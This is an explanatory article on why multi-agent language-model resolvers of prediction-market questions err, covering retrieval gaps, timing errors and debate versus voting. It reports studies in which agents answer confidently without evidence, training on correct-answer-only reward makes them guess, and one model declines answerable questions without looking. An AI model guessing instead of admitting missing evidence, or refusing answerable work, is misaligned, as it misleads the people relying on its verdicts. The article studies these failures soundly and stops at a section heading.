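# Sources of error in multi-agent language-model systems that settle factual questions

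## How a group of language models settles a factual question

A multi-agent resolution system is software that puts one factual question to several language models and combines their answers into a single verdict. The questions have yes-or-no answers and concern dated events, such as whether a bill became law by the end of the year or whether a team reached the final. Each *agent*, meaning one language model together with its instructions and tools, reads some evidence and gives its own answer. A fixed rule then combines the answers, in some systems after the agents have read one another's reasoning. *Resolution* means deciding from evidence whether a stated event happened. The word comes from prediction markets, where people bet on such questions and someone has to determine who won.

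The argument for using several models is that if they make different mistakes, two correct answers will outvote one wrong one. Whether this works in practice depends on where the mistakes come from.

### From the criteria to the verdict

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) asked three models whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. The question came from Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events.

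The process starts with the *resolution criteria*, the written rules that define what counts as YES or NO and set the deadline. The criteria here are very simple. If Powell hosts an episode of that season, the market resolves YES.

A program, not the agents, then ran the search. It added the text of the question to the fixed words "What is the result of this question" and sent this query to Exa, a search engine that matches pages by meaning rather than by keyword. Exa returned ten sources. The program collected their titles, web addresses, publication dates and some extracted passages into an *evidence packet* and gave every agent the same packet.

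Each agent then returned a decision (YES or NO), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a written explanation that referred to the sources. The ten sources on Powell listed confirmed hosts of the season, and none named him. All three agents answered NO and gave the same reason, that several credible lists of hosts left him out.

The system could then combine the answers in two ways. In *independent voting*, the agents never see one another's answers, and the majority wins, here by three votes to none. In a *debate*, each agent reads the other two's decisions and reasons, with the names removed, and may change its mind before the final count. These three agents already agreed, so they had little to debate. Their verdict was NO, but Powell did host, and Kalshi had settled the market as YES.

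The error in this case came from the search, not from the models' reasoning, because the packet lacked the fact that mattered. Kota read wrong answers like this one and sorted them into five types, which arise at different points in the process.

| Where it enters | Error | Kota's name for it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Retrieval gap | Retrieval failure | What the agents read lacks the information that the right answer needs |
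| Reading | Timing error | Temporal reasoning error | An agent misjudges how the date of an event, the date of a report and the period in question relate |
| Reading | Fabrication | Hallucination | An agent asserts a fact, or a reading of the criteria, that its sources do not support |
| Reading, in several agents at once | Correlated misreading | Shared bias | The evidence is there, and the agents misread it in the same way without communicating |
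| Debate | Deliberation error | Persuasive error propagation | The final answer is wrong only because agents saw one another's answers |

A system that only votes can make every type of error except deliberation errors. A majority vote corrects an error only when most of the agents don't make it.

### Resolution, forecasting and fact-checking

Forecasting means estimating the chance that something will happen. Events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, so those failures don't make the forecasts wrong. Forecasters should be judged over many questions on calibration, the match between stated chances and actual frequencies. A resolver works after the fact, when the answer already exists, usually on a public page, so a wrong answer is a mistake.

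Published scores for predicting events are easily confused with scores for finding out what happened. The questions in Kota's study come from KalshiBench, a benchmark that Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built to test forecasting. Nel took 300 questions that closed after the models' training data ended, told each model that it was an expert forecaster, and supplied the question and its description. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right on 69.3% of them. Kota cites this as the best earlier result on the benchmark and compares it with resolution accuracies in the low eighties. Kota advises caution, saying that Nel's models used a different search method. But Nel's prompt contains no search results, and the test depends on the models not knowing what happened. The gap between the scores is therefore no evidence that Kota's system is better at either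 task, because Nel's models were predicting events and Kota's system was reading about events that had already happened.

Fact-checking is more similar to resolution, and Kota compares resolution with FEVER, a benchmark in which systems find evidence and check written claims against it. Resolution also requires applying a contract's criteria. In 2025 the prediction market Polymarket ran a contract on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. The Ukrainian president then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) recounts that some traders called the outfit a suit, while others pointed out that he wore no tie and that the pieces were not a matching set. Both sides had seen the photographs. The contract drew over $200 million in trading and was resolved as NO by a vote. A fact-checker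 could have described the outfit without deciding whether it was a suit, but the contract had to pay one side.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in June 2026. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that stalled after an interim agreement because the contract required a "permanent" peace. Even perfect evidence would not have settled it. Deadlines cause a similar problem in less dramatic cases. If an event happens a day late, news reports that it happened are true, but the market still resolves NO.

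### How markets settle, and why they look to AI

A typical contract on a prediction market pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it does not, so the market can be no more reliable than its method of determining whether the event occurred. Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the largest, use very different methods, neither of which needs a language model.

Kalshi decides the outcomes of its contracts centrally. Each contract states its rules and names the source that will supply the answer. The terms for one family of sports contracts, *TEAMOUTCOME*, rank the acceptable sources, from the official league through news organisations such as the Associated Press and Reuters to the league's broadcast partners. The terms exclude any revision made after the contract expires. According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, an internal markets team decides,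 and a board committee can rule on ambiguous or disputed outcomes. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* gives a settlement time of one hour to more than twelve, most of it spent waiting for the source.

Polymarket relies on outsiders to settle questions through a protocol called UMA. According to Polymarket's documentation, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands. An objector must post a matching bond, which starts a second round, and a second objection sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA's token. A disputed case takes four to six days. The documentation says that anyone may propose, but The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reported a change that restricts proposals to an approved list of proposers. Markets on whether a price will go up or down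 don't use this process. A program settles them by checking which of two averages from a price feed is higher, and a tie counts as up.

People who work on blockchains call any such mechanism an *oracle*, because it brings facts about the outside world to a program that cannot look them up. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that an oracle can guarantee that data came from a particular source, but not that the source is right.

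Most outcomes are uncontroversial, and Kota puts the share of UMA proposals that are disputed at about 1.5%. But the number of disputes is growing with the market. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) counted more than 1,150 Polymarket markets in arbitration in the first part of 2026, already above the total for all of 2025. The voters are also often not neutral. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from May 2026, which found that nine wallets held nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes, and that in more than 300 disputes over a year a voter had money on the disputed market. Gensyn proposes that a language model whose weights and prompt are fixed before trading opens would give the first answer, which only a large majority of token holders could overturn. Gensyn is developing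 such an oracle, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about voters' conflicts of interest does not depend on its proposal.

Speed and cost also favor using a single model, and several groups have tested single models as resolvers. UMA (2025) reported accuracy "upwards of 90%" for an experimental agent that proposes answers. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports accuracy of 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on whether an official result exists. Wen and colleagues tested five models on harder cases, 259 Polymarket markets that had gone through a dispute, using only information from before UMA's decision. They asked each model each question three times and took the majority answer. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's final decision on 232 of the 259 markets, or 89.58%.

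That last figure measures agreement with UMA, which is not always right. In one failure that Gensyn lists, a single large token holder pushed a contract on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States to YES with no evidence of a deal. A model that correctly answered NO would lose a point. The problem is smaller on Kalshi, a regulated exchange that checks outcomes against sources it named in advance. Still, in every study of this kind, the "right answer" is the one the market paid out on.

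Committees of different models are a newer idea. Chainlink's *Swarm Oracle Protocol*, for instance, is a prototype in which several models must reach consensus before a market settles.

The other users are researchers who score AI forecasters. To grade a thousand forecasts, someone has to establish a thousand outcomes, and doing that by hand is slow. The company FutureSearch has built a language-model resolver for this purpose. Here a wrong resolution costs nobody a bet, but it does corrupt the score. A common measure is the Brier score,

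$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 for an event that occurred adds 0.01 to the sum, but if the resolver wrongly records a NO, it adds 0.81. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 90% every time. The expected score is 0.09. If the resolver flips 5% of outcomes at random, the expected score rises to about 0.12, a third worse, through no fault of the forecaster.

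### The KalshiBench study

Kota's experiment, the KalshiBench study for short, is a direct comparison of single models, voting and debate on questions of this kind.

The full benchmark holds 1,531 questions, and Nel allowed at most two from any one series of similar markets. Kota kept only those that closed on or after 1 May 2025, to reduce the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. That left 1,189 questions in 16 categories, about two thirds of them in politics, sports and entertainment. The true answer was NO for 701 of the 1,189, so a program that always answered NO would score 59%.

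The 1,189 rows come from 703 markets, by Kota's count. Of these markets, 486 appear in more than one row, which matches the total if each supplies exactly two rows and the other 217 supply one. Two rows from the same market might cover two companies that could go public in the same year. Kota says that such rows share the same retrieved evidence, so a bad search can spoil both, and the sample contains less information than 1,189 independent rows would.

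For each question, the search returned up to ten sources, none published later than one day after the resolution date, and all agents received the same packet. This is a sensible control for comparing how well models reason, because no model can do better by finding a better page. But it also prevents agents from filling gaps in one another's evidence, as they might sometimes do if they searched separately.

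The three models were DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and one from OpenAI. The paper calls this last model GPT-5 Nano in its methods section but GPT-4o in its results tables, and does not explain the discrepancy.

Every agent had to answer YES or NO. Its instructions were to rely on definitive evidence, favour reports of things that had already happened, and use its best judgement where the evidence was ambiguous. It could give a low confidence, but it had no option for indicating that the packet did not contain the answer. Kota names the missing option as a direct contributor to several of the error types.

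In the voting arrangement, two votes out of three decided the outcome. Kota also computed a version that gave more weight to more confident agents, so one YES at 0.9 could beat two NOs at 0.4. The debate had two rounds. In the first, each agent answered alone. In the second, each agent saw the original packet and the other two agents' answers and reasoning, and was told to change its answer only if it found a specific factual error in its own analysis or specific evidence that it had misread or missed. The majority answer after the second round was final.

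| Arrangement | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 1,189 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% | 966 |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% | 979 |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% | 980 |
| Majority vote | 82.93% | 986 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% | 992 |
| Two-round debate | 76.11% | 905 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages. Three models gave six more correct answers than the best single model under a simple majority vote, and twelve more with confidence weighting. The debate gave 75 fewer than the best single model. When Kota kept only one row per market, the vote scored 81.9% and the debate 75.5%, so the repeated markets do not explain the difference. Kota attributes it to agents talking one another out of correct answers, but agents changed their minds too rarely in the second round to account for a gap of that size.

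All three models are well behind those of late 2026, whichever OpenAI model was used. A current system would probably make fewer mistakes reading the same packets. Better reading would not help with the Glen Powell question, because the packet did not contain the answer.

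## Retrieval gaps: the needed evidence was never read

A *retrieval gap* exists when the information needed for the right answer is absent from what the agents read. The agents can still answer correctly despite the gap. Kota's agents, for example, could answer NO without useful evidence and be right, because 59% of the questions resolved NO. Most errors from missing evidence occur on questions whose true answer is YES, when the agents never read the page that would prove it.

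Sometimes no document records the needed information. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that nobody could resolve because a US government shutdown had halted data collection. In other cases the document exists but the search does not return it. The query may be poor, the record may sit in a database that search engines do not index, or a date filter may exclude the page.

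Third, the search can return the right document, but the software then cuts it to an extract without the key passage. Kota's program passed on highlights from each page, with a cap of 2,000 characters, although it also had a full-text mode. *Needle in the Web* (2025), a benchmark for finding particular web pages, describes an open-source agent, Search-R1, that splits each page into pieces and reads only those that overlap with the search engine's snippet. Search-R1 sometimes had the correct page in its results and still failed to give it as the answer.

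Each kind of gap also needs a different repair, because a better query cannot find a document that does not exist, and more search results will not restore a passage that the software cut.

### Ten sources, none naming Glen Powell

None of the ten sources on the season's *Saturday Night Live* hosts mentioned Glen Powell, so all three agents wrongly answered NO. They reasoned that a real host would appear on at least one of several credible lists, but the lists were incomplete.

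The number of sources a search returns is a poor measure of its thoroughness. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, point out that a semantic search always returns its best matches, even when the answer lies outside its index. Unlike a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks a page, a semantic search does not signal that the answer is missing. A query about the season's hosts will therefore return ten pages on that topic even if none of them is up to date.

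The ten omissions were also not ten separate pieces of evidence. According to Kota, the articles either came out before the announcement that Powell would host or did not mention it. Lists compiled before an announcement all leave out the name for the same reason, so ten such lists are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

An appearance on national television leaves plenty of records, so some document must have existed. According to Kota, the search did not find it. Alternatively, because the agents saw only extracts, one of the ten pages may have named Powell further down, but someone would have to open the pages to check.

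### When silence is evidence

Inferring NO from silence is often reasonable. If the United States had attacked Greenland, as Bosse and colleagues observe, we would certainly have heard about it. The strength of the inference depends on the chance that the search would have surfaced a report if the event had happened. Call that chance $d$, and call the probability of YES before the search $p$. Assuming that no source falsely reports the event, Bayes' rule gives

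$$P(\text{YES}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}.$$

When $p$ is 0.4, close to the share of YES answers in Kota's questions, and a search with a 60% chance of finding a report finds none, the probability of YES is $0.16/0.76$, or about 21%. If the search had a 95% chance, the probability is $0.02/0.62$, or about 3%. NO is the better answer in both cases, but with the weaker search, an agent that answers NO will be wrong on about one such question in five, so it should report a confidence near 0.8.

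If an event was likely to begin with, finding no evidence of it may not justify answering NO. When the prior probability $p$ is 0.8, NO becomes the better answer only if $d$, the chance that the search would have found evidence had the event happened, exceeds 0.75.

Searching again helps if the new search can find what the old one missed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works this out for an agent that must decide whether to keep searching a company's records or ask a person. Let $p$ be the chance that the records contain the item, and $\alpha$ the chance that any one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

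$$q(k)=\frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, this chance falls from 24% at the start to 13% after one failure and 6% after two. In the resolution example, if every event of the kind leaves a findable record, three searches that find nothing would lower the probability of YES from 40% to about 4%. The formula assumes that the searches succeed or fail independently. Three agents that read the same packet have the benefit of only one search, so their agreement lowers the probability only to 21%.

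No amount of searching can rule out an obscure event, because it may have left no page that a search engine can find. Suppose that only 70% of events of some kind leave such a page, and that the prior probability of the event is 40%. Even after unlimited searches that find nothing, the probability that the event happened is $0.12/0.72$, or about 17%.

One of Bosse and colleagues' questions was whether OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its main sanctions list between mid-October and the end of December 2025, under either of two executive orders. Their agents found no search results suggesting that it had, and resolved the question incorrectly. Another question was whether the EU or Italy would finance, or invite bids for, an East African extension of the Blue-Raman submarine cable. If neither did, newspapers were unlikely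 to report it.

One reliable page can prove that something happened, but pages stating that something did not happen are rare, so a NO answer usually depends on how good the search was. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for testing agents, therefore examines the search along with the answer. One of its questions is whether anyone wrote a postmortem for a particular incident. The agent must both answer "no" correctly and have looked in the places where a postmortem would be.

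*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposal for specifying how business agents should behave, also distinguishes a lookup that worked but found nothing from one that failed. A failed lookup never counts as a NO, and an empty result counts as one only if the source's coverage justifies it. A search of OFAC's own record of additions has nearly complete coverage, which puts $d$ close to 1, so an empty result there would settle the question, while an empty web search would not.

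### FutureSearch's resolver

Bosse and colleagues built FutureSearch's resolver, whose agents can search for themselves, unlike Kota's. In autumn 2025 their system drafted 14,073 questions about events due by the end of the year, and 1,499 remained after filtering.

In January 2026, three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each question on the live web. Two had identical instructions and the third had a different prompt. When the three did not all agree, which happened on 131 questions (8.7%), an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker. Where the Gemini agents had a majority, Opus sided with it 74% of the time. The system resolved 436 questions as YES and 1,058 as NO, and annulled the other five, declaring them impossible to resolve.

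An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors in the system's answers. The system had swapped YES and NO on two questions, one in each direction. The other two had no valid answer, and the system should have annulled them. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate from a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate as equally likely beforehand. With four errors in 100, the estimate is $(4+1)/(100+2)$, or 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

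The two missed annulments were retrieval gaps. The expert found three questions in the sample that needed annulling, and the required data were unavailable for all three. The shutdown had stopped collection of the figures for one question, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the data. The system annulled one of the three and answered the remaining two as if it had evidence. At least two of the audit's four errors therefore came from documents that did not exist.

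Gemini was particularly prone to this. On its own it would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, and all five annulments came from Opus. Bosse and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemini's tendency to accept Google's search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source.

They also describe a question on whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road-safety programme on its website before the end of December. By January, the live page could not show what had been on it in December. Gemini saw a "last updated" date inside the window and gave an answer. Depending on its prompt, Opus either recognised that it could not verify the answer or found copies of the page from the right period in the Wayback Machine, a web archive.

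According to Bosse and colleagues, most agents they had used could not get information that required filling in a form or a search box, or content that a page loads only after a click. This made databases difficult to use. The agents were also unreliable at extracting specific values from long PDFs. The only exception the researchers knew of was OpenAI's Operator, which controls a browser. The agents generally did well anyway, because most facts appear in several places, though they occasionally misinterpreted secondary sources.

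FutureSearch's error rate was near 5%, compared with 17% for Kota's voting system, but the questions were not comparable. FutureSearch kept a question only if a checking agent rated it "very certainly" resolvable by another agent, while Kota's Kalshi markets had not been filtered this way. FutureSearch's models were also newer and could choose their own queries, so we can't tell from the two studies how much each advantage contributed.

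### What accuracy by category suggests

Kota did not count how many errors came from missing evidence. The closest available figures are accuracies by subject, shown below in per cent for the categories most relevant to retrieval.

| Category | Questions | Confidence-weighted vote | Best single model | Two-round debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 82.9 |
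| Politics | 311 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Economics | 21 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 42.9 |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 59.3 |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 |

Retrieval gaps would be more likely for questions about cryptocurrency prices than for questions about match results. Many sites report the result of a match, and they agree. A cryptocurrency question may depend on the price at one moment, as in Kota's example of whether Bitcoin would be above $80,000 on 24 March 2025. A price service can answer that immediately, while a web search tends to return commentary, forecasts and prices from neighbouring days.

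Retrieval gaps are only one possible cause of the low scores in Crypto and Companies. Kota also blames ambiguous criteria and contradictory evidence, which are problems of reading. The retrieval explanation also fits Financials poorly. Kota mentions Financials with Crypto as a category with questions that need exact prices at exact times, yet Financials has the highest score in the table.

On Companies, the debate got 34 questions right and the vote got 29, although debating adds no new evidence. Unless the extra five were lucky guesses, the packets for those questions contained enough evidence to answer them. The samples are also small, so with 29 of 50 right, the 95% interval for the vote's accuracy on Companies is about 44% to 71%.

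A direct test would label each saved packet by whether it contained enough to answer the question. Researchers have done this for other question sets.

### Whether models notice the gap

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if the information in it supports some plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. The label can therefore be applied before anyone knows the outcome, but a packet containing only a false report also counts as sufficient. Incomplete or inconclusive information counts as insufficient. A reader who realises that the lists of hosts in the Powell packet are partial would thus judge the packet insufficient, while a reader who takes them as complete would judge it sufficient for NO.

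Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions from three benchmarks by whether the supplied context was sufficient to answer them. With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. When the context was insufficient, models often gave wrong answers instead of declining. Supplying documents also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%.

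Models still answered 35–62% of the cases with insufficient evidence correctly. They sometimes knew the answer from training or could guess it. Guessing is easiest on yes-or-no questions, and every question in Kota's study is yes-or-no, so accuracy could be respectable despite many retrieval gaps.

Useless documents can also make answers worse. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) let agents search normally but removed every result that supported the right answer. Every model tested did worse than it had without search. A resolver is less vulnerable to this because it usually handles events that its models never saw in training.

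The obvious remedy is to tell the model to stay within its evidence. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with three-part questions and reference notes that covered only some of the parts. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the model to answer only from the material, and to say where the material fell short, reduced these rates to 0% and 6%, or 2% and 9% when a stronger model did the grading. The study was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person.

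Chen and colleagues had much less success with a similar instruction. They told 12 small open models of at most 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and some refused more than a quarter of the questions they could have answered.

The difference more likely comes from the kind of gap. Model size does not explain it, since Mohammadi's Llama is also small. Mohammadi's notes were short and left a topic out. Chen and colleagues used longer sets of passages in which a related passage had replaced the needed one, or questions that annotators had written to look answerable from the text. A list of hosts that stops too early is closer to these harder cases.

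Recent models can recognize when evidence is missing if they have an explicit way to say so. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark of questions about satellite images, accepts "insufficient evidence" as an answer. Ten models each gave it in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct, while Gemini 3 Flash gave it in only 5. Some models overused it. On one group of answerable questions, GPT-6 Astra declined in 39% of runs, mostly without looking at an image. It is unknown whether this skill carries over to news articles, and a missing image is probably easier to notice than a missing name.

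Agents may answer even when the evidence they need is missing, and training can make this more common. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) deleted the key evidence from a searchable copy of Wikipedia, and the agents they tested declined to answer only 5 to 10 percentage points more often than when the evidence was there. They then trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the usual reward for search agents, which gives credit only for a correct answer. Its rate of declining on questions with deleted evidence fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%. Under that reward, a wrong answer earns the same zero as "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the model's score.

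Another approach is to judge the evidence separately, before any agent answers. Chen and colleagues built a small scorer that checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether the passages are sufficient when read together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, it ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked directly and 50% for chance. The scorer would help a resolver decide when to search again, but it is wrong in about one comparison out of six, so it cannot guarantee that a set of passages is sufficient.

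Such checks can also wrongly judge evidence insufficient. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) found that models recognise when a factual link is missing but misjudge whether the evidence is sufficient when the answer requires a simple inference. It also warns that a model asked what is missing may invent a gap.

### Looking the answer up instead of searching

For questions about prices and scores, a program can query a database directly instead of using a search engine. UMA made this change to the agent it built to propose answers for Polymarket questions. *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025) reports that the first version made a single call to the search service Perplexity. Adding a component to check the answers reduced fabrication, but many markets still failed because Perplexity "lacked the right source".

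UMA then added a component that writes a short program to fetch prices from the exchange Binance or scores from a sports data provider. Another component decides which questions to send to it. If the data do not exist yet, the agent can return "Too Early", wait five minutes and try again. UMA calls the direct lookups "faster and error-free" but gives no figures.

*FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) reports accuracy on 500 questions that each ask for one number from a company's accounts. The figures here are with each model's extended reasoning turned on.

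| Model | Web search only | Web search and database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |

Claude scored low without the database for two reasons. Its search tool returned only snippets, whereas the other two could open full pages and read tables in PDFs. It also gave up on 55% of the questions, often after finding relevant information. The other two gained about 20 points from the database, which is a better guide to what a database adds. Even that gain is probably close to the best case, because Kim and Huang work for the company that sells the database and drew every question from it, whereas a resolver cannot count on a database that contains every answer.

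*FinNextAssist* (2026) reports similar evidence. Its financial research system, which draws on structured sources, scored 42.7% on questions where the best model with web access scored 12.7%, though the system also differed in other ways. In a separate comparison of eight models with and without plain search, the effect of adding search ranged from a gain of 13.4 points to a loss of 3.2, and four models gained less than one point.

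Agents do badly on questions that require both a database and the web. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) describes an agent that must find a firm's main battery supplier in a database and then check the news for a strike at that company. A common mistake is to find the supplier correctly, search for battery strikes in general, and report one at a different company. On the benchmark's 120 hardest questions, the leading proprietary models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in fewer than 30% of attempts.

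Kota proposed direct lookups for Crypto and Financials but did not test them. The confidence-weighted vote got 20 questions wrong in Crypto, 7 in Economics and 2 in Financials. If lookups had corrected all 29, overall accuracy would have risen from 83.4% to 85.9%. Politics accounted for 64 of the vote's 197 errors, and a price feed would answer few of those questions. The Glen Powell question needed an up-to-date list of the show's episodes.

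## Timing errors: when things happened and when they were reported

An agent can read a relevant, accurate page and still make a timing error. To avoid one, it has to distinguish four times: when the event occurred, when a source reported it, when the system retrieved the source, and the period the question covers.

Suppose a market asks whether a town's mayor will resign by 30 June. The mayor resigns on 29 June, the local paper reports it on 2 July, and a resolver searches the web on 10 July. The right answer is YES, but the resolver could get it wrong in several ways. In the last row, the mayor instead resigns on 1 July, so the right answer is NO.

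| Times confused | What the agent reads | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Event and report | The article of 2 July | The mayor resigned on 2 July, so NO |
| Report and period | An interview of 12 June in which the mayor rules out resigning | The mayor stayed all month, so NO |
| Retrieval and report | The town's website, last edited in May, which still names the mayor | The mayor was in office on 10 July, so NO |
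| Event and period | An article saying that the mayor has resigned | The event happened, so YES |

Kota's evidence packets gave a publication date for each source and one retrieval time for the whole packet. The agents had to work out the date of the event from the text.

### Forecasts for a period that had already ended

Kota illustrates timing errors with a question about the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices. The market would resolve YES if the index rose above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026. The index did, but the packet contained ten forecasts and projections from 2023 and 2024 and no observed prices from the period. All three agents answered NO, reasoning that "forecasts do not count as evidence of an actual crossing".

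They were right about forecasts, but they wrongly treated the lack of observed prices as a sign that the index had stayed below the threshold. A page written in 2024 cannot contain an observed price from 2025, so these ten pages would have lacked one whatever the index did. In the earlier formula for silence, the chance $d$ that the search would show the event is zero, so the search leaves the probability of YES unchanged.

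The S&P error is partly a retrieval gap, because the search failed, as it did for Glen Powell. But the agents in the Powell case had lists from the right season and could not easily have known that the lists were incomplete. In the S&P packet, the publication dates showed that every source predated the period, so the correct answer was that the packet did not contain enough information to tell.

Kota's format did not allow that answer. An agent that had to choose might reasonably have guessed NO, since most of the questions resolved NO, so the timing error is in the reasoning and the wrong verdict alone does not prove it. An agent that answered NO with low confidence and explained that its sources stopped before the period began would have made no timing error.

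A simple program that counted the sources published after 19 March 2025 could have caught the problem before any agent saw the packet. The count would have been zero, which is a good reason to search again. Kota's date filter set a latest publication date but no earliest one. Discarding all older pages would go too far, though, because they often supply useful background.

### Chainlink's test of a single model

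In 2025, Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains, had already named time as a weak point of language-model resolvers. Its test system rewrote each market question with explicit dates, searched through Perplexity or Google's Gemini, fetched the full text of the cited pages, and then used a model to reason to an answer. Chainlink reports that the system, using GPT-4o, got 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes right, which leaves about 178 errors. Accuracy was 99.7% on sports and 84–85% on cryptocurrency and politics, so at most a handful of the errors were on sports.

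According to Chainlink, these errors occur because models handle relative time badly and lose track of when a text was written relative to the events it describes. Chainlink says that rewriting the questions with explicit dates brought a "significant improvement", but gives no figures. Its two examples of the kind of question that caused trouble are whether an interest rate rise was announced before or after a report on GDP, and whether Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

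The first of these is a timing problem. The second also requires a complete record of Musk's tweets, and Chainlink notes that news articles rarely report the number or exact order of such things. Some of the errors it attributes to temporal reasoning may therefore be retrieval gaps. The gap between sports and politics doesn't show which is the cause either, because a match has both a clear end and an official result. Kota's voting system scored lower on sports, at 92.9%, and Kota suggests that this is because KalshiBench includes more season-long and conditional questions.

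The 89.3% figure may also not hold for markets in general. Chainlink tested only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, and journalists probably covered the events behind those markets well. Kota notes that Chainlink did not screen out events the model might have learned about in training, so the model may have recalled some correct answers. Chainlink was also testing a design for its own line of business.

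### Sold in May, disclosed in June

An agent can get every date right and still not know the answer when the parties disagree about which date counts. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), which holds a very large amount of bitcoin, would sell any of it by a given date. One deadline was 31 May 2026.

Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June in a filing with the US securities regulator. According to Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset firm, the price of a YES share implied a probability of 10% before the news and about 80% after. Then, at 1 p.m. New York time, Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." YES shares fell below one cent within seconds.

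Traders twice challenged a proposed NO, which sent the question to UMA's token holders. The token holders settled it as NO on 3 June with 98.6% of the voting power, as The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reported. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) puts the money involved at more than $60 million, while Galaxy gives a trading volume of $301 million.

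The case for YES rests on the original rules. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by December 31, 2026?* reproduces the December contract in the same series. That contract resolves YES if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. on the date in the title, and its main source is information from the company and the blockchain. Galaxy says the rules did not require an announcement by the deadline. The company's own filing dated the whole sale before the deadline.

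Supporters of NO replied that at the deadline nobody outside the company could confirm a sale, so there was no evidence on which to resolve the market. Galaxy, which disclosed that it held YES shares, accepts that someone could make this argument in good faith but calls Polymarket's note a retroactive change of the rules. Galaxy's financial interest is a reason for caution, but the wording of the rules supports its position. The argument for NO is also weaker because the market did not need to settle at midnight. By Galaxy's account, the filing was already public when someone first proposed an outcome.

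The lopsided vote is weak evidence that NO was the better reading, because UMA's voters may have been following Polymarket's note. Galaxy says that they treat such notes as binding and have never overturned one.

A resolver that had read only the original rules and the filing should have answered YES. One that had also read the note would have had good reason to answer NO, and a benchmark that uses the payout as ground truth would count only NO as correct. A contract can make the disclosure date decisive, but its rules have to specify this. Galaxy proposes that every market specify at listing whether the event or its confirmation must fall within the period. The contracts for 30 June and 31 December resolved YES without a dispute because both the sale and the filing came before those deadlines.

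### Date filters that cut too much

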